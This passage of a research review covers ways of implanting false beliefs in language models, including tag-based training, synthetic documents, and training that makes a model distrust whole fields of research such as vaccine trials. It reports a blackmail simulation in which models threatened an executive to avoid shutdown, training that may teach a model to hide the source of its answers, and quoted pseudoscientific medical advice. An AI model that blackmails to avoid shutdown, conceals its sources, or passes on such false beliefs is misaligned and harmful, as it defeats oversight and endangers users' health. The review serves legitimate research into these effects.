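Sutradhar and Roger measured belief by adapting Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. One tag contained the claim that New York is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. They asked the model to plan a trip to Canada's capital with the climate and altitude in mind, or to estimate the capital's elevation.

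Before training, Qwen3-8B's belief rate on unseen false facts was 0.09. Training on 100 other facts raised it to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. Over that range, each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about 0.1, so further gains would require many more facts. The main model, which Sutradhar and Roger used for most of their other tests, was trained on 1,025 facts.

Some of those answers only followed instructions. For example, "according to the information provided, the capital is New York" uses the claim for the sake of the task and cites its source. When Sutradhar and Roger left out answers that cited the prompt, the rate was about 0.54 after 100 training facts and 0.76 after 4,000. The rates were lower for false claims from public datasets than for those from their own collection, at about 0.16 after 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

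When the model didn't cite the prompt, it often presented the fact as a memory. Given a tag claiming that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, it wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995". Models also invented supporting evidence. Sutradhar and Roger gave a version of Llama 3.1 8B a tag with a single sentence claiming that geologists had found the East Antarctic ice sheet thickening by 47 metres, and asked what this meant for the scientific consensus. The model described a research consortium that doesn't exist, credited it with data from real satellites, and wrote that the gain exceeded every projection in a major comparison of climate models.

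The belief was weaker than belief from ordinary SDF. It was less firm for events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which is surprising, since SDF implants such claims most easily. The model also abandoned it more often when challenged. In one test, the user first asked whether the fact was accurate, then objected that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally claimed to have checked them. As in the debate about Kansas, nobody showed the model any evidence. On 80 facts, the original model maintained the false claim after both objections in 0.6% of conversations and the tag model in 47%.

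The larger model Qwen3.6-27B accepted about 90% of the false facts after training on 1,000 or more, but it accepted at most 20% without citing the prompt, so it was mostly obeying the tag rather than believing the facts. This is discouraging for using the method on much stronger models, though Sutradhar and Roger tested only one model of that size.

### Penalising any mention of the tag

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to make the model mention the tag and the system prompt less often. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training strengthened those that scored better than the rest of the group. A response earned a reward if it accepted the tagged fact without mentioning the tag or the system prompt, even in the written reasoning before the answer. When the tag was absent, empty or irrelevant, a response earned a reward if its answer matched the original model's.

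Getting this reward right took several attempts. An early version gave partial credit for indirect references to the prompt, and on direct questions, 78% to 93% of the responses that accepted the fact cited the prompt. At a higher learning rate, the model learned to write almost no reasoning and accepted every fact. Another run raised uncited belief from 6% to 90% but also changed the model's answers when there was no tag. Sutradhar and Roger corrected that by adding more ordinary questions to both stages of training.

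The final version came close to SDF on some tests. Models from three families accepted between 74% and 100% of the claims from public datasets without citing the prompt. But a model can earn the same reward by hiding the source of its answer as by believing the fact, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that their training may have taught it to hide the source. Because they trained against one of their measures of belief, good scores on that measure are now weak evidence that a model believes the fact.

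### Reading activations with the Jacobian lens

A model that has stopped mentioning the tag might still represent the fact as false. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It translates an activation from the middle of a model into words that the model is disposed to say, either immediately or later in the text. It works like this:

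1. Take the activation at one layer and one point in a text. Calculate how much a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, at that point and at later ones. The table of these sensitivities is a matrix called the Jacobian.
2. Average the matrices over many points and many texts. This removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves the activation's usual influence on what the model writes.
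3. Multiply any new activation by the averaged matrix, then by the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for words.
4. Read off the words with the highest scores.

With h for the activation, J for the averaged matrix and W for the model's own scoring matrix, the result is

softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a Claude model to count to five, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Unlike a truth probe, the lens needs no set of sentences labelled true and false. It can only name concepts that fit in a single token, though, and its readings are noisy in the early layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

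Sutradhar and Roger fitted a lens to the original Qwen3-8B and read the activations at the end of the tag, where the model has just finished reading the fact. They counted how many of the ten top words meant something like "false", "mistaken" or "misunderstanding", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over the middle layers:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
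| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained with the tag method | False | 0.013 |
| Trained with the tag method | True | 0.010 |
| SDF on one false fact | That same fact | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false fact | False facts taught to other SDF models | 0.324 |

The tag model's activations hardly distinguished a false fact from a true one. This remained true when Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, so the old lens had not simply missed a signal that fine-tuning had changed.

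Part of this change spread beyond the tag. For simple false statements placed in the system prompt without a tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. The activations therefore carried about 80% less of the falsity signal in a case where the model was supposed to be unchanged.

A low count of falsity words also gives little evidence about whether the true answer is still active. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used the lens on Minerva-7B, a model trained largely on Italian text, with false claims in its prompts. In 25 cases the model gave the false answer although the right answer still ranked high in the lens reading. Removing the direction for the false answer from the activations restored the right answer in 11 of these cases, while removing a random direction never did. A tag model could likewise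 have "Ottawa" active while it writes about New York.

The tag model must keep the true fact, because it returns to it when the tag is gone. The lens was of limited use for telling whether that knowledge interferes while the tag is on. Among the tag model's facts, the falsity count did not predict which ones the model would abandon under pressure until after reinforcement learning, and then only moderately well.

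### Damage to the sense of what exists

Training on confident documents about things that don't exist could make a model readier to believe in other such things. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with 24 invented names, each paired with a real thing of the same kind: the mineral orrenite with olivine, for example, and the Zarethian Accord of 1847 with the Treaty of Tordesillas. They asked whether each was real or fictional, began the model's answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

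p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

They averaged p over three wordings of the question and three system prompts, none of which contained a tagged fact. If a model separated real things from invented ones perfectly, the gap between their averages would be 1.

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
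| Tag method | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The SDF figures are averages over 25 models, each trained on a different false fact. All of the loss came from accepting invented things as real. The loss was much smaller for famous fictions such as Hogwarts, where the gap was 0.925 after SDF and 0.985 after the tag method. The tag method did less damage to the distinction between real and invented things even though its model was trained on about a thousand false facts instead of one, perhaps because the training tied the falsehoods to the tag. The estimates are rough because there were only 24 pairs, and the uncertainty ranges for the tag model and the original model overlap.

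*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar loss in Llama-3 8B, but in the other direction. Its author used a truth probe on plain statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China. After SDF on one false claim, the gap between the probe's scores for true and false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, mostly because the probe rated true statements lower. Training on neutral dialogues did not change the gap, but training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so some of the damage may come from training on unusual text of any kind. Ordinary SDF can also harm a model's writing. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that 2% to 10% of one large model's outputs trailed off into gibberish.

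The tag training also changed how a model behaved. Sutradhar and Roger ran a simulation in which an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The original Qwen3.6-27B used the affair as blackmail in 121 of 240 runs, and the version with tag training and reinforcement learning did so in 33 of 240. The drop is welcome, but the method was not meant to cause it. Putting a fact in the tag, such as that the company was real, made no clear difference. Goals worked better in the ordinary system prompt than in the tag.

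### From one fact to a field of research

An operator who wanted a model to set aside vaccine research could not just list the findings in the tag, because there are too many and most questions that depend on them don't mention them. For example, a question about how many measles cases to expect in a town with few vaccinated children depends on the research but may not mention any study.

Experiments with simulated knowledge cutoffs show how hard such questions are. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to ignore everything they knew from after a certain date, a body of knowledge defined by time instead of subject. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who was president, but only 19.2% of the time when the later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect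 the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. Models trained to reason before answering did much better, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding on about 70% of the indirect questions.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff date and recall a relevant fact from before it. This raised GPT-4o's success on a filtered set of the indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up the events the model was meant to ignore.

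These experiments used only prompts, and training like Sutradhar and Roger's might work better. The tag would have to describe the field and what the model should think of it. Longer contents seem feasible. When Sutradhar and Roger rewrote a fact as a news article, uncited belief fell from 0.77 to about 0.4, but after reinforcement learning it stayed at 0.69 or above. Training examples would be harder to find, because the model learned to accept unseen facts by training on hundreds or thousands of others, and there are far fewer fields of research than facts. A developer might have to divide the sciences into narrow fields or invent some.

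Documents for a whole field would also have to describe the real vaccine trials and dismiss them, giving a reason that doesn't apply equally to trials of heart drugs. The present method gives the model no practice at discounting real studies, because an editing step removes every allusion to the true fact. The ordinary questions would have to be harder too, because an irrelevant tag teaches the model little about where vaccine research ends. The model would need questions about heart trials, immunology and medical statistics with the vaccine tag switched on, and answers that match the original model's.

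## Teaching a model which sources to trust, and when

With the tag method, an operator must list every claim the model should accept. A developer could instead train a model to trust some sources more than others, so that it could judge reports nobody had listed. In the vaccine example, the model would have to discount a medical journal's reports on vaccines but still rely on its reports on heart disease. Trust here means how far a model's answers follow what a source reports. Training can change this, but almost every experiment so far has used sources that are as reliable on one subject as on another.

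### Tags that mark good and bad definitions

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model could infer which of two sources to learn from. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people, and replaced most of the names with random strings such as "xyz". Some training texts were definitions that linked a string to a real name. Each began with one of two tags, also random strings, that identified its source.

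The fine-tuning had two stages:

1. The model saw definitions along with questions and answers about the same strings. When the reliable tag introduced xyz as Cleopatra, the answers fitted Cleopatra, for instance that xyz was a queen. When the unreliable tag introduced abc as Socrates, the answers fitted somebody else.
2. The model saw definitions of new strings, with the same two tags but no questions or answers.

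Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. But when the researchers asked about the new strings, the model's answers followed definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the other tag. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from later text, an effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning. The effect was small but statistically clear, and stronger in larger models. However, on direct questions about whom a string stood for, the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen, and the researchers are unsure why.

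The distrust seems to affect the model while it is learning, not when it answers. With the standard word order, the researchers could not predict from the model's activations during a question which tag had introduced the person. If the same holds for real sources, a model keeps no usable record of which journal it learned a fact from. Training it to distrust the journal would then affect what it learned next, but would not remove the vaccine findings it had already learned.

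The model learned how far to trust each source as a whole. The researchers assigned people to tags at random, so each tag was as reliable about queens as about scientists. In a further experiment, they added exceptions. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it and learned from whichever definitions fitted the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted. This is a bad sign for a developer who wants to make only a small exception. If vaccine papers make up 5% of what a journal publishes, a model that judged the journal as a whole might accept them along with the rest. But the exceptions in this experiment were spread among people at random. The model might have learned to treat scientists separately if the exceptions had all concerned them, but the researchers did not test this.

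### Web addresses in pretraining

Pretraining text normally carries no label for its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding each document's web address before its text, then omitting the addresses for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them. The model learned faster, and starting a prompt with a suitable address, real or invented, could steer its answers. The addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

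According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as one trained without them did after 100 billion, while labels for quality or topic did not noticeably speed up training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with such labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt.

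A model trained this way has seen what each website publishes on vaccines and on heart disease, so it has the information it would need to make an exception for one subject. But these experiments measured how fast and how well models learned, not which sources they trusted. A web address also doesn't show whether a text is right, only where it came from.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

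New sources mostly reach a deployed chatbot through its prompt, for example as search results. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news website gave a certain figure, and asked again. A model with good judgement should change its answer more when the website is reliable. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change ranged from only about 0.02 to 0.06 across the models, and newer and larger models did no better.

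The models' ratings of site reliability were somewhat accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with a score that combines several published ratings. But even when Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before answering, the correlation between actual reliability and the size of the change was only about 0.09.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a similar gap with much worse sources. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. Because the subjects were invented, a model could not use prior knowledge to check a claim. They then gave models three tasks, with instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources. In the first, the only relevant document came from an untrustworthy source, and the model was supposed to answer "I don't know". In the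 second, a good and a bad source gave different figures. In the third, the model had to write a summary from one good and one bad source without using anything from the bad one.

These are the failure rates, in percent, when the bad source was 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire, and the good source, if there was one, was Britannica:

| Model | Bad source alone | Contradiction | Summary |
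|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 1.3 | 40.7 |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose Britannica over a forum post when the two conflicted, so it could tell them apart, but it nearly always repeated the post when that was its only source. Gemini sometimes noted in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included a detail from it in the summary. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. Still, a developer who asks a model whether it trusts vaccine trials may learn little about whether it uses them.

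### Rewarding a model for trusting the right context

Training a model to resist bad information can make it ignore good information too. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, built a test called MIST to tell these apart. It has 1,000 questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and other areas, and each one appears in four matched conditions:

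| Condition | What accompanies the question |
|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing |
| Misleading | Context that points to a plausible wrong answer |
| Correct | Similar context that points to the right answer |
| Irrelevant | Related text that doesn't help |

The context might be a forum reply, a search snippet or a lecture note. The main measure, SC2W, is the share of answers that go from correct to wrong:

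SC2W = (questions right when clean but wrong when misled) / (questions right when clean).

GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate at 10.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 12.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 12.9%. The small open model Qwen3-4B answered 94.5% of the clean questions correctly, but misleading context turned 35% of those answers wrong, or about 330 questions.

Sun and colleagues then trained two small models with a method they call SCOPE. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when misled. From each they took the correct response, r⁺, and the misled one, r⁻, and placed this same pair after all four versions of the prompt. They trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that makes one response in a pair more probable relative to the other. With z for the prompt, π for the probability the model now gives a response and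 π₀ for the probability it gave before training, each response has the score

s(z, r) = β log(π(r | z) / π₀(r | z)),

where β sets the scale. The loss for one condition is the average of

−log σ(s(z, r⁺) − s(z, r⁻)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both scores are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If the correct response pulls ahead by 2, the loss falls to about 0.13. SCOPE gives the four conditions equal weight:

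L = ¼(L_misleading + L_clean + L_correct + L_irrelevant).

The balance between conditions matters more than the formula, as a comparison with DPO on the misleading condition alone shows. All figures are percentages:

| Model and training | Clean | Misleading | Correct | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 35.0 |
| Misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 19.1 |
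| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 31.5 |
| Misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 20.6 |

After training on misleading context alone, Llama did worse with a correct hint than with no hint, as if it had learned to avoid whatever answer the context suggested. A model trained only to dismiss vaccine studies could likewise learn to dismiss studies in general, unless its training also included matched examples of relying on heart studies. For Qwen, though, a simple warning in the prompt did nearly as well as SCOPE, cutting SC2W to 18.3%.

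SCOPE always rewards the right answer, whatever the context, so a model can often tell good context from bad by solving the problem itself. In a version for vaccines, though, the developer would reward the model for rejecting a sound vaccine trial and accepting an equally sound heart trial. The model could not work out which to accept by judging the evidence, so it would have to go by the subject.

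### Documents that the model silently corrects

A developer could also leave the model's training alone and control which documents the model receives. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ranked search results by multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source. On 120 health documents, this raised the share of relevant results in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. They used the same weights for every subject, but a developer could easily vary them by subject too. Suppose that, for a question about vaccines, a journal article has a similarity of 0.9 and a dissenting pamphlet 0.6. If journals had a weight of 0.2 and pamphlets a weight of 1, the article would score 0.18 and the pamphlet 0.6, so the pamphlet would rank first. On heart disease, journals could keep their full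 weight.

The model might still not pass on what the pamphlet claims. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, gave models short documents and asked for a one-sentence summary. Each of their 940 pairs of documents used the same text with a different central claim, presented as the conclusion of a large study. In one pair, the claim was either that mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA or that COVID-19 vaccines alter it permanently. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate note of disagreement. The main measure was

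FaithGap = faithful summaries of claims the model agrees with − faithful summaries of claims it rejects,

with both terms in percent.

All the models had a positive gap, from 3.8 points for a small model without safety training to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some softened "confirmed" to "claims" or called the study debunked, while others refused or treated the document as fiction. In the most serious failure, which Zahraei and colleagues call silent inversion, the model reported the opposite of the document's claim without disclosing the change.

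Much of this came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the model Tulu 3 70B, silent inversions on safety-related claims, which include health misinformation, rose from 6.2% of summaries before DPO to 46.9% after it. The preference data could have the same effect under another training method, so DPO itself may not be the cause. Asking models to reason first often made their summaries less faithful. Telling them to report only what the document stated helped most models but made five of the fifteen tested less faithful, partly because it also discouraged honest disclaimers.

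This is a nuisance or a safeguard for most users, depending on the document, but it is an obstacle for someone who wants a model to follow a rejected account. A chatbot loaded with fringe papers may present the mainstream view as if the papers supported it. If a developer uses a model to summarise dissenting studies, or to write training documents based on them, the text may contradict the intended account. Test results are also harder to interpret, because a model that gives the standard answer may have either rejected the document or misreported it.

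A developer with access to the training can reduce the problem. When the researchers rebuilt the preference data to favor faithful summaries of rejected claims, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Writing style also matters. On 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, models were still often unfaithful, but they mostly hedged the claims and almost never inverted them.

These results look like the reverse of the SMeL Test, where models repeated fan fiction as fact. Here, models rejected what looked like a major study. A likely reason is that the models in the SMeL Test had no earlier view of the invented agencies, whereas the models here already had firm views on vaccines and DNA. Zahraei and colleagues found almost no gap on contested political and moral claims, where a model has no settled answer. A model's existing beliefs about a claim may therefore matter more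 than the claim's source. If so, training a model to distrust a journal on vaccines would do little unless the training also changed its beliefs about vaccines.

### The same source on different subjects

None of the tests described so far keeps the source fixed and changes only the subject. The reverse is common, as in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which uses equally plausible conflicting claims so that only the sources differ. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that Drugs.com is more credible on drugs than on films, but no large dataset rates sources by subject, which is partly why they used news sites. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* presents claims on many subjects in the same style, but the claims also differ in how strongly models reject them.

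The closest experiment is in Guan (2026), *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*. The prompt describes an invented village where two people forecast the river level each week. A log shows that one was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. One of them then endorses either a natural explanation for a local event (a summer fever comes from the goat pens) or a spiritual one (the fever comes from the spirits of a burial ground). The model rates how likely the explanation is to be true, from 0 to 100.

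In five of six models, natural explanations scored 18 to 30 points higher when they came from the better forecaster. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. Models can therefore give a source more credit on some subjects than on others without special training. The gap between natural and spiritual explanations arose partly because the models already gave spiritual claims almost no chance of being true. But the gap remained in four of the five models when Guan told them that they lived in a village where spirits exist.

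In prompts where the better forecaster explained that a river spirit supplied the forecasts, its advantage on natural explanations shrank by about 5 to 18 points in all six models, even though the log was the same. A reason to doubt the source on one subject made the models trust it less on another. Telling a model that vaccine makers have bought the journals could likewise make it trust those journals less on other subjects.

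The log covered only river levels, so no model saw a source being right on one subject and wrong on another. Goat pens and ghosts are also much easier to separate than vaccine trials and heart trials. Models can struggle even with clearly marked boundaries. In *MisleadQA* (2026), the context explicitly stated its scope, but models recognised only 62% of the time that it did not apply to the question.

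Guan proposes a follow-up in which one informant has a record on natural predictions and another on spiritual ones, and both endorse the same claims. That would show how models use a record they can see in the prompt. To find out whether training can produce the same kind of selective trust, researchers could adapt the two-stage design of Krasheninnikov and colleagues:

1. Invent two medical journals, A and B, and many findings about made-up vaccines and made-up heart drugs. The model should have no earlier view of them and should find them about equally plausible.
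2. Fine-tune the model on the journals' reports, together with questions and answers about the findings. The answers contradict journal A's reports on vaccines and agree with all the other reports.
3. Fine-tune it on new reports from both journals on both subjects, without any answers.
4. Ask about the new findings, and count how often the model's answers follow the reports.

Each combination of journal and subject is one cell of the experiment. With made-up percentages for how often the answers follow the reports, the main possibilities are:

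| What the model has learned | A on vaccines | A on heart drugs | B on vaccines | B on heart drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To distrust journal A | 30 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| To distrust vaccine research | 30 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| To distrust A on vaccines only | 30 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Testing journal A alone could not separate the last two rows, and testing only vaccine reports could not separate the first from the last. All four cells are necessary. A single number summarises them:

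(A on heart drugs − A on vaccines) − (B on heart drugs − B on vaccines).

It is 0 in the first two rows and 50 in the third. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with the journals and subjects swapped, in case one set of invented reports is easier to learn.

A developer who wants a model to set aside all vaccine research, whoever publishes it, is aiming for the second row. The training answers should contradict both journals on vaccines, and the test should add a third journal that the model has never seen. If the model relies on the new journal for heart drugs but not for vaccines, it has learned to distrust vaccine research in general. If it relies on the journal for both, it has probably learned only that A and B are unreliable on vaccines, and would still accept vaccine trials published elsewhere.

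## Pseudoscience about food safety that spread to other subjects

A developer can train a model on answers that already have the desired attitude to the evidence, rather than teach it which journals to distrust. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained one model on 100 answers that dismissed standard advice about handling food. It became more credulous about every subject they tested, including the weather and ancient history.

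### Three answers to each question

The questions were technical, for example about what determines how fast bacteria grow in perishable food. For each one, a Claude model wrote three answers:

- An accurate answer in a scientific style. On bacterial growth, it gives the "danger zone" of 40 to 140°F and typical doubling times, and notes that *Listeria* can still multiply in a refrigerator.
- An accurate answer in the tone of a wellness publication. It gives the same danger zone, but talks about keeping food "wholesome" and describes the writer's own kitchen habits.
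- A pseudoscientific answer. It claims that the danger zone is more flexible than people are told, that scientists fixate on temperatures, and that the writer trusts the senses over thermometers.

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. The training examples contained only questions and answers, with no description of the speaker or the attitude behind them. All three sets passed OpenAI's moderation check, including the one with false safety advice.

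### How far the change spread

Graham and colleagues use the term breadth for the range of subjects on which a model changes. To measure it, they asked each model questions in many categories and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4.1 then scored every answer from 0, for a rigorously scientific style, to 1, for a credulous style that relies on things like intuition and ancestral wisdom. For a question p, the shift is

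Δ(p) = s̄(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄(p, original model),

where s̄ is the average score of the five answers. The shift for a category is the average of Δ(p) over its questions, and a change is broad if this average differs clearly from zero in many categories. These are some of the results:

| Category | Original score | Shift, accurate | Shift, wellness tone | Shift, pseudoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
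| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Science | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| Weather | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.41 | +0.86 |
| History | 0.11 | −0.06 | +0.38 | +0.87 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.19 | +0.53 | +0.71 |
| Financial decisions | 0.33 | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.58 |
| Neutral control | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The pseudoscience model scored 0.97 out of 1 on science questions, which left almost no room for a larger shift. The wellness-tone model shifted less, but its change was no more limited to food safety. It shifted by 0.48 on new food safety questions, the same as on health questions and slightly less than on architecture questions.

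The control questions were about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. In parallel experiments on political slant, Graham and colleagues found that training hardly affected the answers to these questions. Here, even training on accurate answers shifted them by −0.27. The control questions don't depend on scientific evidence, so part of the shift is probably just a change in how the model writes.

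The scoring instructions also required the judge to ignore whether an answer was correct. An answer could get Roman history right and still score high because it appealed to the wisdom of our ancestors. So the 0.97 doesn't mean that the model got nearly all of its science wrong, and a developer can't use these scores to check whether it could still correctly identify which drugs lower blood pressure.

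Relying on a model as judge is another weakness. Graham and colleagues rescored the economics part of their political experiments with three other models and got nearly the same shifts, and a multiple-choice version with no judge gave consistent results. They did not repeat these checks for the credulity scores. They also chose the categories by hand, so they would have missed changes on subjects they didn't include.

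### Dangerous beliefs and school mathematics

A separate test came closer to measuring harm. Graham and colleagues wrote 40 user messages expressing dangerous beliefs or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and had the judge score how firmly each model pushed back, from 0 (endorsed the belief) to 1 (corrected it thoroughly). The original GPT-4.1 averaged 0.74. Training on accurate answers raised the average to 0.82, while training on the wellness tone lowered it to 0.58 and training on pseudoscience lowered it to 0.10.

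One user was skipping insulin because they believed blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes. The pseudoscience model replied that, with clear energy pathways, "your pancreas remembers its true ancient function". Another user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts. The original model firmly corrected this, but the wellness-tone model responded sympathetically and called the user's wish to take decisive action understandable. In both cases the advice changed as well as the style, though neither subject had anything to do with storing food.

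The pseudoscience model also accepted fringe claims outside medicine. It defended the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, and suggested that only a few dozen people had died in Tiananmen Square. On prompts designed to draw out extreme views, its extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.63 on the right-wing set and from 0.11 to 0.60 on the left-wing set. Graham and colleagues observe that it tended to agree with any claim presented as a challenge to the mainstream, whichever side it came from.

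The pseudoscience model also became worse at mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 94.6% to 78.4%, while no other model in the study changed by more than one percentage point. Some of the pseudoscience model's other failures could therefore come from a general decline in reasoning, which may also make it worse at spotting a user's mistakes.

For this reason, Graham and colleagues treat the wellness-tone model as the cleaner case. It scored 94.5% on the mathematics problems, so damage of this kind can't explain why it became credulous. Its training answers were also accurate, so a model can become more credulous across many subjects without being taught anything false.

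The experiment lacks a fourth set of answers that make false claims about food safety in a rigorous scientific style. Training a fourth model on such answers would help a developer find out whether the spillover comes from the false claims or from how they are argued. SDF provides roughly this kind of text, since its invented documents about baking cakes at 450°F cite measurements and studies. The pseudoscience answers instead reject measurement itself, a reason for doubt that applies to every science.

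### Showing the model examples instead of training it

Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few examples in its prompt and its weights stay the same. They put five of the training questions and answers in the original GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to continue with the same style and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of examples. The extra shift from fine-tuning is what they call amplification:

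amplification = Δ(fine-tuned) − Δ(prompted).

For the wellness tone, the results were as follows. The fine-tuning figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table.

| Subject | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety, new questions | +0.10 | +0.48 | 0.38 |
| Health | +0.14 | +0.49 | 0.35 |
| Science | +0.05 | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Religion and spirituality | +0.15 | +0.49 | 0.34 |
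| Parenting and education | +0.21 | +0.30 | 0.09 |

The prompted model shifted in the same direction as the fine-tuned one on each of these subjects. GPT-4.1 therefore probably learned in pretraining that people who write about food this way also tend to be credulous about religion and child-rearing, and fine-tuning made it act on that connection more strongly. But the instruction to use the same style on all topics must account for some of the prompted model's shift. Graham and colleagues kept that instruction to avoid exaggerating how much fine-tuning amplified the effect.

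Few-shot prompting has been suggested as a low-compute way to preview where fine-tuning will change a model, but it can mislead. In one of the political experiments, it predicted spillover in the wrong direction. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved the model 0.31 to the right on criminal justice, while prompting it with examples of the same answers moved it 0.11 to the left.

### Inferring a kind of speaker

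The results fit the idea that a model learns what kind of speaker would give the training answers, then answers everything as that speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a general version of this idea, building on the view that a pretrained model can simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to, and each training answer makes the assistant more like someone who would give that answer. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, but they use it to explain emergent misalignment. It would also explain the food-safety results, since a person who distrusts thermometers probably doubts weather forecasts too.

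A calculation shows why such a model would apply its new identity to other subjects. Like the earlier calculation about journals, it is only an illustration. Suppose that before training, the model assigns a probability of 98.9% to the assistant being a careful speaker, 1% to its being a wellness writer on every subject, and 0.1% to its being a wellness writer on food alone. Suppose also that each training answer is twice as likely to come from either wellness writer as from the careful speaker. Twenty answers multiply the odds in favour of a wellness writer by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes the careful speaker very unlikely. The two wellness writers would give the same answers about food, so the odds between them stay at ten to one no matter how many such answers the model sees. After training, the model assigns a probability of about 91% to the assistant being a wellness writer on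 every subject.

Answers on other subjects could change this. If the training also includes ten answers about gardening in an ordinary style, and the writer who uses the wellness voice only for food is twice as likely as the other to produce each one, the odds become about 100 to 1 in that writer's favour. Ten answers about computer code might have no effect, because both writers would produce the same code.

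Graham and colleagues found similar patterns with other training data:

- **Economics.** They trained models on 200 left-leaning or right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, with no mention of parties or politicians. Across ten other categories, including medicine and criminal justice, the models moved by about 0.2 on average in the matching political direction.
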